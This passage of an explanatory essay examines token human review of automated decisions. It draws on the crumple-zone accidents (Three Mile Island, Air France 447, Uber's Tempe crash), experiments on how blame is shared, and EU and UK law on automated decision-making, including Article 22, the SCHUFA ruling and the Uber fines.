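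The lists describe people and machines working separately, but adding a person to an automated process changes that person's job. A bank may want a loan officer for her flexibility, yet she may spend the day watching for rare mistakes, which people do poorly, at a pace that leaves no time for judgement. The bank can then end up with a process that is slow and inconsistent because of the person and still as rigid as the machine was alone.

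Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise fully automated system that includes a person as a rubber stamp. One of his examples is a system that uses airline booking records and social media to pick out passengers for police to search. Officers are formally free to ignore its suggestions, but Wagner thinks they very rarely would, partly because the police use the searches to find out how well the algorithm works. Officers also have little time. The EU's border agency says that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know such systems, and gives no figures for how often officers ignore a suggestion.

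Wagner suggests seven signs of quasi-automation:

- The reviewer has little time for each case.
- The reviewer lacks the qualifications for the task.
- The reviewer carries heavy liability if something goes wrong.
- The organisation gives the reviewer little support.
- The reviewer has to adapt to the system, when the system should serve the reviewer.
- The reviewer can't see all the relevant information.
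- The reviewer lacks the authority to change decisions, or very rarely does so.

An auditor could check most of these signs without knowing the right answer to any case, which makes the list much easier to use than a seeded-error test. Cigna's medical directors, for instance, were qualified, but according to ProPublica they had neither the time nor the patients' records. The last sign is less reliable because a low override rate proves little. Green also warns that requiring regular overrides makes a faulty algorithm look supervised while people override it in the wrong cases.

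Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go further and object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company makes a product sound better for the environment than it is. They argue that the phrase makes sense for a remotely controlled robot, because information travels from its sensors to a person and instructions travel back to its motors, but that a loan decision has no such return path. The phrase therefore doesn't show what the person sees, when they can step in, or whether stepping in makes any difference. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to find out whether the person helps to train the system or to make its decisions, what effect the person is meant to have, and what evidence there is of that effect. They conclude that if the person has no evident effect on decisions, the claim is probably humanwashing.

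Wilson and colleagues offer an argument without data of their own, though they plan to survey and observe people who do this work. Their test would also catch many honest organisations, because few have measured what their reviewers do, and a company that has never checked may sincerely believe its own description. The term is therefore more useful for describing what a company claims about its review than for explaining why it makes the claim.

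Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe the reverse tactic, "agency laundering", in which someone obscures their own responsibility by having a technology take the action. An organisation can do both, blaming the algorithm when a customer complains that a decision is harsh and pointing to the reviewer when a regulator asks about the algorithm.

### What a person can offer besides accuracy

A review can serve a purpose even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person may serve, and several have nothing to do with accuracy. For each role, it is useful to ask whether a reviewer who never reads the file could fill it.

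| Role | What the person is there to do | Possible without reading the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and unsuitable results | No |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Only if the failure is obvious from outside |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | No, except by repeating the system's |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Doubtful |
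| Accountability | Answer for the result | In name only |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes, if the step takes any time |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | Yes |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Partly, by passing on results |

Most of the roles a reviewer can fill without reading the cases benefit the organisation, the regulator or the reviewer. The friction a review adds can also help the people affected, as it did for Cigna patients with small bills before PxDx.

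The best-known argument for having a human decide, however accurate a machine might be, is based on dignity. The argument is that a machine that decides something important about a person treats them as a set of data, and so as an object. Crootof and colleagues separate a strong version, in which a human's involvement is respectful in itself, from a weaker one, in which the human has to do something useful, such as consider the person's circumstances or let them respond. They find the weaker version easier to accept, but a reviewer who hasn't read the file doesn't meet its requirement.

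Only the strong version of the dignity argument could justify keeping a reviewer who doesn't read the cases, and even then the justification is weak. If the insult lies in deciding about people without considering them as individuals, a doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds has committed it too. The signed letter arguably makes the insult worse, since it implies attention that the patient never received. Not everyone accepts that automated decisions are degrading. Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who calls the stark version of that view "anachronistic". They also note that protecting dignity in one way may cause other harms, including to dignity. A person wrongly accused of fraud, for instance, has little reason to feel respected because a human made the accusation.

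Mercy is harder to dismiss as a reason for review, because a merciful decision can look like a mistake. Suppose a benefits rule correctly requires a penalty for a missed appointment, and an official waives it because the claimant's child had just died. The break-even calculation counts the waiver as wrongly overturning a correct output. An organisation that wants its reviewers to make such exceptions should therefore count them separately from errors. To know about the death, the official has to read the file or speak to the claimant. Even then, a risk score may make mercy less likely, without anyone intending it to. Green reports experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score.

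People may also want a human decision so that they have someone to argue with. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that work on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional using the AI, when it should ask whether the person being judged "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" the decision. An appeal to someone with authority can provide that room, even if the original decision was fully automatic, but an approval given before the person has heard anything can't. Green points out, however, that appeals put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal.

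Legitimacy is another reason to keep people in charge of public decisions. Green notes that agencies owe their authority partly to their officials' expertise and discretion. If officials stop using either, the real decisions pass to whoever designed the system, often a company that voters can't remove. Crootof and colleagues say a judge should perhaps keep a central role in sentencing even if an algorithm became better at predicting who would reoffend. They add that France bans automated decision-making in its courts.

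A reviewer who reads nothing can still make a decision look legitimate. In a study cited by Crootof and colleagues, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it, although the source of the data mattered far more. An agency could therefore gain acceptance by adding a reviewer's signature, as long as the public believed that someone had considered the case. The kind of legitimacy Green describes, however, requires officials to use their authority.

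These arguments can justify paying for a human decision that is no more accurate than the AI's, but the organisation then has to provide the benefit it claims, and it can check whether it does. If the bank says it keeps its loan officer so that applicants can put their case to a person, it can start by counting how many applicants she has spoken to.

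## How blame falls on the person who approved

If the bank wrongly refuses the decorator a loan, it can look up in seconds which officer approved the refusal, but it is harder to decide whether the officer deserves the blame.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for a bad outcome. The person must have had control, meaning that what they did or failed to do contributed to the outcome, and knowledge, meaning that they understood the situation well enough to foresee the harm and prevent it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies both conditions to people who oversee AI.

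Approval that is only a formality weakens both. An officer who reads only the agent's half-page doesn't know that it leaves out nine months of the decorator's income. Ignorance is a poor excuse when a person could easily have found out, but the officer would have had to redo much of the assessment to discover the omission.

The approver's control is also limited, though this is easy to miss afterwards. Suppose she receives 60 proposals an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, so she can check at most one in five. When a customer complains, a manager opens that customer's file and concludes that the approver had time to check it. That is true of any single file, but she did not have time to check them all and could not have known which one would lead to a complaint.

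The person who approved the bank's refusal bears some responsibility, since it needed her approval. But the bank's log looks the same whether she studied the file or clicked without reading it, so anyone who relies on the log will tend to overestimate her responsibility for the error.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote about a "responsibility gap" in the use of autonomous machines. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for cases in which opaque technology and a complicated organisation make it hard to find anyone immediately responsible for a harm. The developer never saw the decorator's application, and the bank's managers chose a system with a good record but did not decide his case. Most philosophers don't count the AI as a moral agent, so blaming it achieves little.

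Appointing a nominal reviewer gives nobody more knowledge or control, even though it appears to fill this gap by having somebody make the final decision. The reviewer may even know less than the developer or the bank, since they could have tested the agent on people with seasonal incomes and she could not.

Chiodo and colleagues explain why her part is so easy to identify. They borrow from the theory of computation, treating the person as an outside source that a program can consult, and describe three arrangements:

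- In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only let the machine's output go ahead or stop it.
- In an *endpoint action*, the machine asks one real question at the end, such as which of several routes to take, and the answer settles the result.
- In an *involved interaction*, the machine and the person exchange questions and answers throughout the work.

A question counts as real only if its answer can change which results are possible. A bank officer who can only accept or reject a finished recommendation is doing something close to trivial monitoring, even if the bank calls her the decision-maker.

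According to Chiodo and colleagues, these arrangements involve an unavoidable trade-off. When a person only clicks once at the end, anyone can see what that person contributed, but the machine's reasoning stays hidden. Twenty exchanges along the way would make the reasoning easier to follow, but would also make it harder to tell whose input caused a mistake. The evidence of the officer's involvement is therefore clearest when she has the least to do.

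"Unavoidable" may be too strong. A log might show that the agent collected only three months of statements and never asked the officer whether that was enough. An investigator could then see where the error began, even if many exchanges followed.

### Two accidents and a name for the pattern

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish says this can happen by accident or by intention.

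Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no indicator showing that these valves were closed, and no direct gauge of the cooling water. Operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

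Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission later found problems throughout the plant's management and called for better control-room design, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The operators did make the accident worse, but they did not meet the knowledge condition, and other people's choices had kept them ignorant. Plant managers had also known for weeks that the filters were clogging and had kept the reactor running.

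In Elish's second case, control is the main problem. Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Brazil in 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so it returned control to the pilots and removed the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. Neither pilot could tell from the control sticks what the other was doing. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

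American news reports focused more on the pilots than on Airbus, which knew that the sensors could ice up on this model and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft and had little practice flying without the computer's help.

According to Elish, pilots are blamed partly because of the rules for certifying autopilots. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does and the plane still crashes, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A contract can shift blame to the person who approved a decision in the same way if it says that an AI system only makes recommendations, because a wrong recommendation then counts as normal operation.

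Neither group of operators was approving proposals one by one. A feature that Tesla proposed in 2015 comes closer. A self-driving car would change lanes only after the driver approved the change by pressing the turn signal. The car would decide when to move, but the manoeuvre would be attributed to the driver who approved it.

Elish doesn't claim that every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and blame went to its manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. The public also learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries, whereas Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the first days after a dramatic event. By that reasoning, reviewers of insurance claims or loans may be safer from public blame than pilots,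 because the harm from their decisions emerges slowly. Cigna's patients sued the company and none of its doctors. But a signature makes a reviewer more exposed, because it suggests that they had a chance to spot the problem, which the Therac-25 technicians did not have.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel as a human on the loop, there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

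| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looked down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle | Looked down |
| 1.5 | Saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
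| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Watched the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The software had nearly six seconds to respond, but each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movements and treated her as a new object, either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

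Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car covered about 60 feet in that second, and the operator got no warning. Once the delay ended, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether. It calculated that it couldn't avoid the collision, so it did not brake hard even to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

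The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

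The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, according to the phone's records. She told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. Video showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

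That finding makes her a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could have braked at any moment and known what was happening by looking up. Chiodo and colleagues stress that the alert gave her only 0.2 seconds, roughly a person's reaction time. This is a serious criticism of the alert, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert.

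The same two conditions apply to the company. Uber controlled the software, the braking rules and the staffing. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. The unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Supervisors could have used the camera pointed at the operator on every trip to see who was looking away, but the NTSB found that they rarely checked. The agency described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation, a risk that Uber had not adequately recognised. Uber had reason to know about this risk, because Google had already changed the direction of its own self-driving programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control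 back to a person in an emergency.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car and the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame.

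According to Elish, Tempe's police chief told a reporter within days of the crash that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the backup driver. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) note that a county prosecutor investigated Uber and cleared it of criminal charges. Chiodo and colleagues write that criminal liability fell on the operator.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and changed its own software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Only the company could have made these changes, and prosecuting the operator would not have shown that any of them were needed.

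### Five places to look for a failure

Chiodo and colleagues use the Tempe crash to test a taxonomy of the ways in which human-in-the-loop systems fail. It has five categories:

- the machine, for example when it meets an input its designers did not expect
- the workflow, including too little time or too little power to intervene
- the interface between person and machine, such as an incomplete display or poor training
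- the person, through fatigue, automation bias or a lack of courage
- outside circumstances, such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands

They find all five kinds of failure in the Tempe case. The software did not recognise a pedestrian. The workflow expected one person to hover her hands over the wheel for long periods with little to do. The set-up let her watch a video, and she was inattentive. They count the legal response afterwards as the fifth, external failure. An inquiry that stops at "human error" covers only one of these failures, her inattention.

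The researchers drew the first version of the list from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, then compared it with published work. The checklist does not measure how common each failure is or how much each contributed to a particular accident. Two people could agree on every item for the Tempe crash and still disagree about whether the operator deserved most of the blame.

Chiodo and colleagues warn that companies can use the human in these systems as a scapegoat. They want courts to be cautious about holding one person wholly liable, except in cases of deliberate malice or serious negligence. Even in those cases, they say, designers remain responsible for building controls that limit what such a person can do. The operator's conduct in Tempe might well count as serious negligence, so the exception could cover the example they rely on most. Their point about designers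 still applies, because a working check on operators' attention might have caught her inattention early in the trip.

### How onlookers divide the blame

Elish chose her cases because they illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. Awad and colleagues tested for the pattern in five experiments with invented crashes. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian, then rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. Some cars had a primary driver and a secondary driver whose job was to step in when the first made a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

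A reviewer who approves a wrong proposal is like a secondary driver who fails to correct the primary driver's mistake. When a human and a machine shared the driving and both erred in this way, people blamed the human more. In the first experiment, with 786 American participants, the gap in blame was about 17 points on a 100-point scale.

Most of this gap seems to come from leniency towards the machine. In the second experiment, a fully automated car that killed someone received a rating of 75.6. When the car did the same thing but had a human backup who also failed to act, its rating fell to 59.5. Each figure combines ratings of the car and its manufacturer, so a backup who did nothing useful reduced the blame on the manufacturer as well.

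In the other kind of mistake, which resembles a wrong override, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver steered into the pedestrian. Participants put nearly all the blame on the driver who intervened, with no reliable difference between people and machines. The regression estimates from the first experiment imply blame ratings of about 85 for a human who wrongly intervenes and 76 for one who fails to correct the machine. The machine's rating is about 19 in the first case and 57 in the second. If people judge reviewers the same way, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame has a reason to approve, because the machine will take more of the blame if the decision is wrong.

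The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The gap between human and machine was about 11 points when the researchers presented the crashes as newspaper articles, but only 2.6 points when they repeated that test with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Participants also knew the crashes were invented, and real crashes come with emotional detail and other people's opinions. Awad and colleagues suspect the pattern extends to judges and doctors who work with AI, but did not test this. They also worry that jurors would be too lenient with manufacturers.

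### When the reviewer blames the machine

Reviewers can also shift blame onto the computer by saying that it recommended the decision. The engineer Mary Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for the distance that a machine can put between a person and the consequences of a decision. Awad and colleagues mention a suspicion that some judges rely on risk scores to reduce their responsibility if someone they release commits a crime. In one such case, public attention went to the algorithm instead of the judge.

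Faas and colleagues tested whether limited choices make people feel less responsible. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each one, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action. A simulated AI greyed out any actions it rated unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six actions and others from four, two or only one. Participants could also reject every action, but this didn't solve the drone's problem.

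People with a single action available were much like a reviewer who receives one proposal. In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the right action available, so these people decided faster and more accurately than the others. They rejected the single action in only 22 of 700 decisions, about 3%. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. The people with one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two or more, and felt they had known less and done less to cause it.

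The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Having just two buttons to choose from was enough to make people feel more responsible for losing the drone, even though nobody in these groups could have saved it in the last round. Faas and colleagues warn that this may tempt designers to offer "pseudo-choices". For example, a bank could make its loan officer feel more responsible by adding a second button, without giving her any more information about the applicant.

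These participants were mostly inexperienced, and no real drone crashed. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were or how others would judge them. It does help show who or what people hold responsible when they feel less responsible themselves. Participants with one option did not hold the developer significantly more responsible than the others did. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility, because its abstract reports no change but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

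So a reviewer may feel that the machine decided, while outsiders feel that the reviewer did. Suppose the decorator complains. If the bank blames the officer, it can send her for retraining. If it accepts her excuse that the agent recommended refusal, it can apologise for a system error and correct the decorator's file. Either way, it can close the complaint without asking who set the agent to collect only three months of statements, who tested it before the bank bought it, or who decided one officer could handle 60 cases an hour. Chiodo and colleagues describe a "two-way deferral of responsibility", in which people rely on the machine to be right and its designers rely on people to make it safe.

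### Agreeing to take the blame

A reviewer chose the job, is paid for it, and is expected to answer for the decisions. On this view, it is fair to blame the reviewer when a decision goes wrong, much as it is fair to blame a captain who was asleep when the ship ran aground.

The argument has some force, but agreeing to bear the consequences of a mistake is different from being at fault for it. An insurer, for example, agrees to pay for fire damage it didn't cause. If a bank openly paid its officer extra to accept that she would lose her job whenever the agent made a serious mistake, she might have no complaint about losing it. But nobody would have learned why the agent failed, and it would still be false to say that she had judged the case badly.

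A reviewer can be at fault only if they accepted a task they could perform. Chiodo and colleagues cite Sterz and others (2024), who give four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight.

To understand what she was agreeing to, the loan officer would need to know how often the agent is wrong, what kinds of applicant it gets wrong, and what its summary leaves out. She would also need to know how many errors people in her position usually catch, and that they tend to check less over time. An organisation that has never tested its reviewers doesn't have this information, so it can't have told her, and she can't have agreed to the job with that understanding.

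To have real power over the decisions, she would need not only a reject button but also the freedom to ask for the missing statements, take longer over a difficult case, refuse to approve a batch she had not read, and report that the agent seemed to be failing, all without a penalty for falling behind. If she can refuse only by resigning, her consent is better evidence that she needs the salary than that her reviews are good.

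By this standard, it is fair to blame the operator in Tempe for watching television. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and she could have watched the road. After she joined in June 2017, Uber made her job harder by removing the second operator. She is still responsible for not watching, but that does not reduce Uber's responsibility for leaving one person to watch alone and rarely checking whether she did.

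Professionals have a weaker excuse than most. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's medical directors knew they were not reading patients' files, and as licensed doctors they were better placed to object than a clerk would have been. They may have had no way to know that a particular denial was wrong, but they knew patients would take their signatures to mean that a doctor had judged the treatment unnecessary. It is fair to blame them for giving that impression, even where the denial was correct.

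## What the law accepts as human involvement

A doctor's signature can mislead a court or a regulator, as well as a patient, about whether the doctor considered the case. This matters because many laws depend on whether a person took part in an automated decision. A *threshold rule* restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so it does not apply if a person takes part. A *duty rule* requires a person to oversee the system or make the decision.

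Token approval can defeat both kinds of rule. A bank that adds a nominal reviewer might avoid a threshold rule written to cover its loan refusals, or appear to comply with a duty rule. Each therefore needs a test of how much the person must do. If the review fails the test under a threshold rule, the law treats the decision as automated, and it may still be lawful if the bank meets extra conditions. If the review fails under a duty rule, the bank has broken the law.

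### Europe's rule on decisions made by machine alone

The best-known threshold rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Scholars used to disagree about whether it banned such decisions or only let people object to them. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) explains that the EU's Court of Justice settled the question in December 2023, ruling that the ban applies by default, even if no one objects.

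An organisation may take a solely automated decision only if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. It must then protect the person's interests, in most cases by letting them reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

Green objected that such rules, read literally, have no effect once anyone signs off on the decision. Europe's data protection regulators had already rejected the literal reading in 2017, when they wrote in guidelines that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a machine's output to people without any real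 influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

An organisation can show a reviewer's authority and competence with a job description and a training record. It is harder to show that the reviewer considered the relevant data in each case, and this is where a ceremonial review is most likely to fail. Cigna's medical directors, for example, had the authority and the qualifications but not the patients' files. However, the regulators' test does not require the review to improve decisions, so a reviewer who reads every file but overturns more right answers than wrong ones would pass.

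### When a score is already the decision

The 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman credit after SCHUFA had supplied information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it declined to give details, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only did preparatory work and that the lender made the decision, which would mean that Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

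The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when lenders draw strongly on it, as Lölfing and Boardman explain in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method, and the lender probably couldn't because it did not know the method.

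This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a signature. Even if a loan officer signs every refusal, the score already counts as a decision if she nearly always follows it. But the test relies on what happens to applicants, so, like an override rate, it doesn't distinguish a careful officer with an accurate score from one who approves without checking.

Lölfing and Boardman, who advise companies, call the court's premise questionable. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts usually require lenders to consider other factors besides the score. They think the ruling covers only scores that carry heavy weight, and that regulators who apply it to AI-based decisions in general overstate it. They are right that the ruling depends on the finding about lenders' behaviour, and another court might find differently on other evidence. But the German court's finding was about lenders' actual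 practice, which may differ from what their contracts require.

If the decorator's bank buys its assessments from an outside company and refuses nearly every applicant with a poor assessment, the SCHUFA ruling could make that company responsible under Article 22. If the bank runs the agent itself, the remaining question is whether the half-minute the officer spends on the summary counts as meaningful human involvement.

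The answer affects what the decorator can find out. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that people must get a concise and intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company cannot refuse just by claiming a trade secret, because a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests. In 2022, Sweden's regulator fined the bank Klarna partly because its privacy notice listed the types of data it used but not the circumstances that always led to a refusal. According to Mike, national courts disagree about whether this right to an explanation extends beyond Article 22 decisions. Where it doesn't, an applicant also loses the explanation when a nominal reviewer keeps the decision outside Article 22.

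### Uber's fraud team in Kraków

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a review process at Uber for which there was little evidence beyond the company's own description. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them, and the drivers asked for the data behind the decisions. Uber told the court that people had made those decisions, and that its risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud.

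WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, says the court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases where the team contacted a driver after the first block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) says the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop". In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

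Uber claimed human involvement, so Uber had to prove it, and the company had too little evidence. The court did not need to find that the Kraków team had clicked without reading. An organisation in that position may lose even if its reviewers were conscientious. The case shows that having no evidence carries a legal risk, even though leaving a review unmeasured may keep awkward results out of a lawsuit.

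### A fine of €824,990,000

The largest penalty for automated decisions also involved Uber, but the finding was different. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

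Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, for instance because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, the Dutch authority found, permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator, the CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding against Uber to "the complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the process, and says Uber has since stopped both violations.

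Uber disputes the facts. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the suspensions. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, and the fine was almost 2% of that turnover, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision.

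The fine shows that automating such decisions can be very expensive, but it gives little guidance on how much review is enough, because the authority found no review at all. If Uber persuades the appeal judges that people did take part, the judges may have to decide whether that involvement was more than token. The 2023 ruling suggests that having a person click to approve decisions would not protect a company, though one that reads only the headline about the fine might conclude that it would.

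### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The new wording would turn the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of when organisations may make them. The three exceptions would remain, but the one for contracts would apply even if a person could have made the decision. At present, an employer that relies on this exception has to explain why people could not do the work.

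The change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Mills & Reeve's article of 4 November 2026 still describes the existing rule as the law. If the new wording passes, companies will have less reason to employ a nominal reviewer, because openly automating a contract decision will be easier to defend. People subject to these decisions would lose some protection against automation, but they would be more likely to learn that a decision was automated.

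### Britain allows automation but adds safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, an idea the old law left to regulators and courts.

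Organisations may take significant decisions this way if they inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular cases. A government could therefore make the test stricter or declare that a quick click is enough.

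The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, involvement is meaningful if the reviewer:

- assesses the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- is able to influence that outcome
- has the discretion and authority to change the decision
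- has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- takes into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply these tests to every decision about a person before it takes effect, and the organisation to record what the reviewer did. Designing the software or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. Spot checks aren't enough either, because nobody reviews the cases outside the sample. This is a reasonable reading of "involvement", but it leads to an odd result. A bank whose experts thoroughly examine one refusal in twenty may learn more about its errors than a bank whose staff skim every refusal, yet the first bank's other refusals still count as solely automated.

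One of the ICO's examples shows how little the tests may require. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the attendance data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement. If the clock is wrong, the data will be wrong too, and the manager may have no way to notice, but the decision still counts as hers under the ICO's standard.

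The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains a separate version of the rules for police and other law-enforcement bodies. These bodies can skip the four safeguards where they need to, for instance to avoid harming an investigation, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards and has a meaningful part in doing so.

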